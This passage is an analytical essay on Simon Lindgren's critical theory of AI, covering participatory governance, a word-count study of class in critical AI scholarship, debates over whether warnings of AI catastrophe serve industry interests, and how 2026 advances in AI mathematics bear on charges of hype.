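Lindgren takes his answer from Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a practical discussion, one that people settle by giving reasons and not by threats or rank. He applies this to AI in a passage that Christensen quotes, writing that the moral architecture of algorithmic systems must rest on "the practical participation of those that are affected".

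Lindgren's version is more demanding than the Habermas principle he starts from, because it requires residents to take part in practice. Habermas's wording covers norms that people approve or could approve, so a conscientious official might satisfy it by working out alone what residents would accept.

It is unclear who should be invited. A patrol model affects residents of both districts, victims of crime, people whom officers stop without cause, the officers themselves and whoever labelled the data. They will not all agree. If the norm needs everyone's approval, residents of B who want more patrols can block a change that residents of A want, and the old split continues. A workable scheme would need representatives and some kind of majority vote, but Habermas's test would then no longer guarantee that the result is valid.

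Which decisions residents get to make matters at least as much. They might decide whether the police buy a model at all, whether it predicts arrests or victims' reports, how many mistakes are tolerable, or when to switch it off. An agency that asks them only how many mistakes are tolerable has already made the main decision, whether to buy the model, without them.

Participants also need some power to refuse. Without it, the police can install the system despite a well-argued objection. That power might be a binding vote, control of the budget or an individual right to opt out, though people can't opt out of patrols in their own street. Nothing in Christensen's account suggests that Lindgren specifies any of this.

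The social theorist Aaron Benanav offers a more detailed institutional design, for the economy as a whole. In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, he proposes investment boards made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. Firms would submit competing proposals, and the boards would fund those that most improved social outcomes for their cost. The public would have real power to refuse a proposal, since a board could decline to fund it, but a minority that lost the vote would still have little protection.

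### Christensen's objection to Habermas

Christensen objects that Habermas doesn't belong in this book. Habermas trusts that reasonable conversation can lead people to a shared truth, but the post-structuralists, Christensen's name for thinkers such as Foucault, deny that this kind of reason exists. Habermas uses "discourse" to mean a discussion in which people test claims, whereas Lindgren elsewhere defines it as "power and knowledge embedded in language and social practice". By Lindgren's definition, a citizens' assembly on patrols is another place where power operates. Engineers will sound authoritative there, and residents will have learned which questions seem sensible to ask.

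This objection is serious, and there is another like it. Marcuse thought domination was built into technology. Habermas disagreed, and thought the trouble began when technical reasoning crowded out public discussion of goals. Lindgren accepts something close to Marcuse's diagnosis but adopts a remedy designed for the problem Habermas described.

Lindgren could keep the assembly and give up the theory's claim that agreement makes a norm valid, which he doesn't seem to need. Foucault's ideas can help check how a discussion went, for example who set the agenda and whose evidence counted. Participants could then treat their agreement as provisional and reopen it when somebody shows that it was lopsided. The argument for participation would be that people with a say can better protect their interests, which is true whether or not reason leads everyone to the same conclusion.

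### Morozov's case for taking control

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, thinks the left should aim for more than better rules. His September 2026 essay in Flamman, *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* ("How AI can become a force for liberation"), opens with Loren Cole, a 37-year-old cook in Lancashire. In July 2024 a parking company fined Cole £60. He contested it with ChatGPT's help, won in court, billed the company for his time and came away with £462.

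Morozov concedes that this is not a revolution, but he warns that the left will doom itself if it dismisses AI's appeal as false consciousness. That warning applies to part of Lindgren's account. Cole was not deceived about his interests, and the tool helped him against a stronger opponent. His case shows that AI need not serve whoever already has power, though one case can't show which side gains more overall, since parking companies can use chatbots too.

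Morozov's theory starts from Marx's idea that people put their abilities into the things they make. Under capitalism these abilities come back to them in a distorted form. Managers with stopwatches, for instance, extracted what workers knew about their jobs and handed it back as instruction cards. Morozov argues that with AI people get back the abilities themselves, such as advice, strategy and judgement, but as private property they rent by the month. He thinks Cole's case almost certainly became training material, though this is a guess, and that Cole's ingenuity passed to a company's model while his neighbours must start from nothing. The left has concentrated on who gets what, and Morozov wants it to also ask who inherits these stored abilities, and to turn them into something people hold in common.

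This adds ownership to Lindgren's proposal, and a more hopeful view of the technology, similar to Marcuse's. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, which INDEP's *Recording Of Socialism After AI Talk By Evgeny Morozov Uploaded* (2026) summarizes, Morozov argued that the left has difficulty because socialist thought lacks a good theory of how people act through technology.

Morozov had earlier criticized the faith in participation directly. In *Socialism After AI*, a piece in The Ideas Letter that is mainly a critique of Benanav, he argues that people form their values partly by using AI, so they have no stable position from which to govern it. He points out that nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and that millions of users are still working out what authorship or teaching now means. He thinks more inclusive boards would not help, because they depend on people already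 knowing what they value.

The argument is plausible for chatbots but weak for the patrol model. A resident whom officers stop every week can object without first discovering new values. People have long judged the schools and markets that helped form them, and nobody concludes from this that voting on schools is pointless.

Morozov proposes experimenting instead. A city might maintain open models trained on public documents and use them in clinics and housing offices, while artists and archivists build models for endangered languages. People would try these arrangements and then change or abandon them, which would produce evidence that no assembly could get by discussion alone. But Morozov wants the city's models to run "under rules set by residents", and somebody must decide when an experiment has failed, so he too must say who takes part and whether they can refuse.

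## 2024 to 2026: the account tested on AI research, AI risk and AI progress

In 2024 Ericson, Lindgren and a third colleague published a study of how much researchers in critical AI studies, the field that examines AI in terms of power, inequality and political economy, write about class and capitalism. If they write little about these topics, Lindgren's main concerns are marginal even among researchers likely to share them.

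### Where critics write about class

The team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, in June 2023 and found 1,212 records. Ericson did most of the sorting, in random order, and the team kept 380 articles that dealt critically with AI or its effects on society. They obtained 309 of these in full, 300 of them in English, with about 2.6 million words altogether.

A machine learning method then turned each article into a list of 300 numbers, so that articles with similar vocabulary got similar numbers, and an algorithm sorted the articles into six groups. The team chose six partly because the resulting plot was easy to read. Two of the groups, with 95 articles between them, were mostly about capital, labour, power and surveillance. They used the vocabulary of standard Marxist analysis, including words like "surplus", "commodity" and "struggle".

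Ericson and colleagues concluded that the language of class and capitalism is relatively confined to this subfield, while gender, race and colonialism appear more widely. Their counts support only part of this conclusion. The last column below is calculated from their averages. If critics used a word evenly across the 300 articles, 32% of its uses would be in the subfield, which has 95 of those articles.

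| Word or stem | Uses per article in the subfield | Uses per article elsewhere | Share of all uses in the subfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 | 67% |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 | 60% |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 | 58% |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 | 44% |
| raci- | 7.84 | 7.36 | 33% |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 | 17% |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 | 9% |

The conclusion is right about capitalism, gender and race, but wrong about colonialism, which is mentioned about as disproportionately in the subfield as Marx is. More than half the uses of "class" are outside the subfield, though some of these are probably technical, since "class" is also the machine learning term for a category. The paper also states that references to patriarchy are more frequent in the subfield, but its figures are 0.55 per article there and 1.24 elsewhere.

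Lindgren's summary on Bluesky was that the field addresses race and gender more than class and capitalism. That is clearly true of gender. It is less clear for race, because words beginning with "raci-" and words for capitalism both appear between seven and eight times per article on average, although the count leaves out the word "race" itself.

The search also limits what the study can show. An article needed a term for AI and at least one critical term, such as "Marx", "capitalism", "feminism" or "racism", in its title, abstract or keywords, unless it used the phrase "critical AI studies". The authors admit that this is potentially circular, since their choice of words shaped the field they measured. They reply that they were asking how much critics discuss capitalism, not whether they do. That answers the objection only in part, because the search also affects the amount they found. The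 search terms included capitalism but not class or labour, so the team would probably have missed a study of warehouse workers whose abstract never mentioned capitalism.

The sorting has a similar problem. As the authors point out, an algorithm that groups articles by vocabulary will produce groups with different vocabularies, so only the size of the differences is informative. A rough check on a wider literature may be more informative. Of 49,254 records on AI in the social sciences and humanities, 330 (0.7%) mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords, though many of the records are for studies that only use AI as a tool.

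The result about "bias" matters most for the ideology argument. Ericson and colleagues suspect that scholars of capitalism avoid the word because it makes far-reaching social problems look like fixable glitches. If they are right, Lindgren's argument also applies to the critics themselves, whose vocabulary may make a social arrangement look like a technical matter. But word counts can't confirm this suspicion because they don't distinguish criticism from endorsement, and Ericson and colleagues found that many articles mention corporate ideas about fairness to criticize them.

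They also noticed that some critics add theories of race or gender to applied AI research, where other aims can suppress the deeper criticism. The Marxist articles are more independent but may lack evidence, and some of Lindgren's claims about disruption are open to the same complaint. The authors want class analysis "seamlessly integrated" into mainstream AI research, although their own reasoning suggests it might lose its force there.

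In *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities*, Xiao and Verdegem (2025) instead propose combining political economy with cultural studies, the study of how people interpret and resist the systems around them. They think political economy alone tends to reduce everything to economics, and that cultural studies alone can overlook structural constraints. Their framework includes ethnography, which researchers applying Lindgren's account could use to find out whether couriers accept the way a delivery app represents them.

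### Lindgren's other work since 2024

Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) applied the argument to a government plan in *The Swedish AI Commission’s Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*. Question Zero seems to be what problem AI is supposed to solve, since Lindgren's research centre announced the piece under the headline "AI is not the answer, until we know the question". A government that plans how to adopt AI before asking this question treats adoption as settled. This is a good example of naturalization because it can happen without anyone making a false claim.

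Two other articles from 2024 are less directly about ideology. With Agnes Liminga, Lindgren studied how people talk about data activism. They found two camps, social justice advocates and established elites, and asked who is really behind the agenda. With Anne Kaun, he introduced the term "programmable politics" for political life that platform design, algorithms and AI increasingly shape. They thought such politics could increase democratic engagement as well as centralize control, which is more hopeful than much of the book. At Umeå University's critical theory seminar in May 2025, Lindgren was due to show researchers from several disciplines how the theory could help them design AI studies, a modest version of the integration he and his co-authors had called for.

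### Can a warning of catastrophe be ideology?

Lindgren does not seem to have published anything on AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI under human control, or on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He describes his subject on his Umeå University staff page as politics, power and resistance where society meets digital technology. Applying his account to warnings of catastrophe is therefore an inference. He comes closest in the 2024 article with Ericson and others, which calls generative models "inherently inscrutable" because nobody really understands how they work or fail. Many AI safety researchers would agree, but the article's concern is marginalized groups and democratic institutions, and it does not discuss AI escaping control.

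Some of Lindgren's Swedish colleagues have taken a position. After an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023), in *Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI*, argued for addressing AI's actual impact instead of causing alarm about theoretical risks from superintelligence. (One of the signatories is Helena Lindgren, not Simon.)

By 2026 many of the calls for restraint were coming from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined legislation that would require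 the leading labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

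Someone using Lindgren's account could argue more broadly that people who talk of a moving frontier take AI's advance for granted and discuss only its speed, so Question Zero never comes up. They could add that the people giving the warnings also know the systems best, which makes them the obvious advisers on what to do. Compliance costs may protect those people too. If testing cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run but 20% to that of a $100 million one.

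Garibay-Petersen and colleagues add an argument about democracy. They read 31 texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists", five by critics and three that presented several views. They treat AI as what the historian Reinhart Koselleck called a mobilizing concept, which people use to bring about the future they seem to be describing. They argue that urgent warnings leave little time for democratic choice and shift decisions to whoever seems best able to respond, which tends to mean the technology companies and compliant officials. Warnings about "humanity" also obscure that some groups have more to lose than others, which makes it harder for those groups to organize.

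The 2026 proposals fit this reading less well than the 2023 texts do. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that catastrophists and enthusiasts both see only one possible future. But people who ask governments to pace AI deliberately must believe that its speed can be chosen, so they agree with Lindgren at least about inevitability.

The charge of capture also needs checking against each part of the plan. The waiting period doesn't obviously favour the leading lab. Suppose one lab finishes a model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally good one on day 60. With a 90-day wait, they can start using these models to build successors on days 90 and 150, so the rival is still 60 days behind. Testing costs could deter newcomers, but if the law covers only the leading labs, a small firm pays nothing until it has nearly caught up. Better evidence would come from knowing who appoints the evaluators,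 who reads their reports and whether officials ever block a training run that a large lab wants.

Complaints about regulatory capture can serve an interest too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the enthusiasts in the 2023 texts, wanted AI companies to build as fast as they could, but not to use incorrect claims about risk to achieve regulatory capture. Investors may gain from light regulation, just as established companies may gain from heavy regulation.

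None of this shows whether the danger is real. Under Geuss's distinction, a belief with a suspect origin can still be true. A company that sells fire doors profits from warnings about fire, but inspecting the wiring is the way to check its warning about a particular building. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's warning because Anthropic might gain from it would also have to dismiss Dignum and colleagues, who asked for better research funding and offered as a model the Swedish programme that published their statement. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the comparison explicit by treating critical scholars as one of three narrative groups, alongside those who warn of existential risk and those who want to accelerate AI.

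If a speaker stands to gain from a claim, that is still a good reason to look for others who support it, and some do. Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist whom Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, said in 2023 that he had thought the longer-term danger was too far off to worry about until progress unexpectedly sped up. The employees who signed the July letter may lose money if slower development lowers the value of their shares, though they could also gain if new rules hold back competitors.

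Past predictions about AI justify some suspicion of current ones. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and attributes this partly to opportunism. But the evidence has changed since December 2025, when El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had yet observed any of the steps that are supposed to lead to catastrophe. By July 2026, people who build AI were asking in a letter for ways to pace its automated development, and such automation is usually an early step in these scenarios. A letter is weaker evidence than a measurement, and automated research is a long way from extinction, but it has become much harder to argue that nothing has happened.

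Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common arguments that have had little rigorous examination. To support it, a critic would have to show that legislators who hear about extinction do less about pay or surveillance than they otherwise would. Attention to extinction could also help address present harms, since an evaluator inside a lab could test models for discrimination if the law required it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously while rejecting superintelligence narratives, so concern for one kind of harm needn't exclude the other.

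Lindgren's account seems most useful for deciding who should control the pace if the danger is real. Amodei's plan broadly divides this power among the labs, outside evaluators and the government. Lindgren's principle of participation would also give the people affected a say. Sixty to ninety days is very little time to organize a public debate about a new model, so those people would probably have to agree in advance on the conditions for a lab to continue.

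### What AI's progress changes

In April 2024 Ericson and colleagues wrote that futurologists and marketers had successfully built "unjustified hype" around AI, and that marketing mystified the "poor functioning" of generative models. This has held up poorly as a judgement of what the technology could become. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

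Garibay-Petersen and colleagues have a similar problem. They argued that confident timelines for AI lacked a solid technical foundation, and relied heavily on studies of GPT-4, a 2023 model that struggled with arithmetic and did much worse on programming problems posted after its training. They also wrote that models had trouble with problems very different from those people had already solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also doubted several forecasts, including Amodei's, reported in January 2024, of human-level AI in two or three years. His forecast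 was probably too early, but it was a better guide to 2026 than the limitations they listed.

The business results are much less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is compatible with the results in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to reorganize a company to use it. A firm has to change how its staff work, and may then have to pass the savings on to customers because its competitors have the same tools. The effect may also have grown at the companies that reported one. Still, anyone who promised in 2024 that AI would soon raise profits at most companies was exaggerating.

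Only the charges of hype and poor functioning in Lindgren's account depend on AI working badly, so critics now need to make them about particular products or promises. The claim that systems trained on past data reproduce the past also needs narrowing. A system trained on old proofs can find a new one because the new proof can be checked independently. The claim still applies to police who train a patrol model on their own records, because they have no such check unless someone compares the records with other evidence.

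The people in the assemblage can be hard to see even when AI succeeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but saying only that AI solved the problem leaves out the question of whose ideas the agents used.

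The argument about workers does not depend on AI falling short. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer think that critics who concentrate on hype have picked the wrong target. Even if AI does a job worse than a person, an employer can use it to push down wages if it is cheap enough, as IKEA and fast fashion took customers from better and more expensive goods. The threat of replacement may be enough in a pay negotiation. They make a similar point about the US State Department, which uses AI to find visa holders whose speech it objects to. The system's errors serve the policy, because flagging the wrong people means more visas are lost and more people are afraid to speak.

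Blix and Glimmer also claim that AI models are inherently unable to tell bullshit from anything else, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of pages of correct mathematics. Their argument about wages doesn't need this claim, and better AI strengthens that argument because it lets employers carry out the threat. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues point out that better AI also wouldn't settle who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Some researchers want to keep the word "hype" but broaden its meaning. In Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, one of the founders of critical hype studies describes hype as a matter of power, since some people are much better placed to create it than others.

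AI progress makes the argument about inevitability more important, but also harder to apply. When AI was weak, a manager who said the company had no choice but to adopt it was often wrong. As AI improves, a company that refuses it may well lose to one that doesn't, so the manager may be right. Legislators, unlike managers, can change the rules for all companies at once. Horkheimer made much the same point about an economy that nobody plans. Countries can also face this kind of pressure from one another, which is presumably why the July letter called for an international effort.
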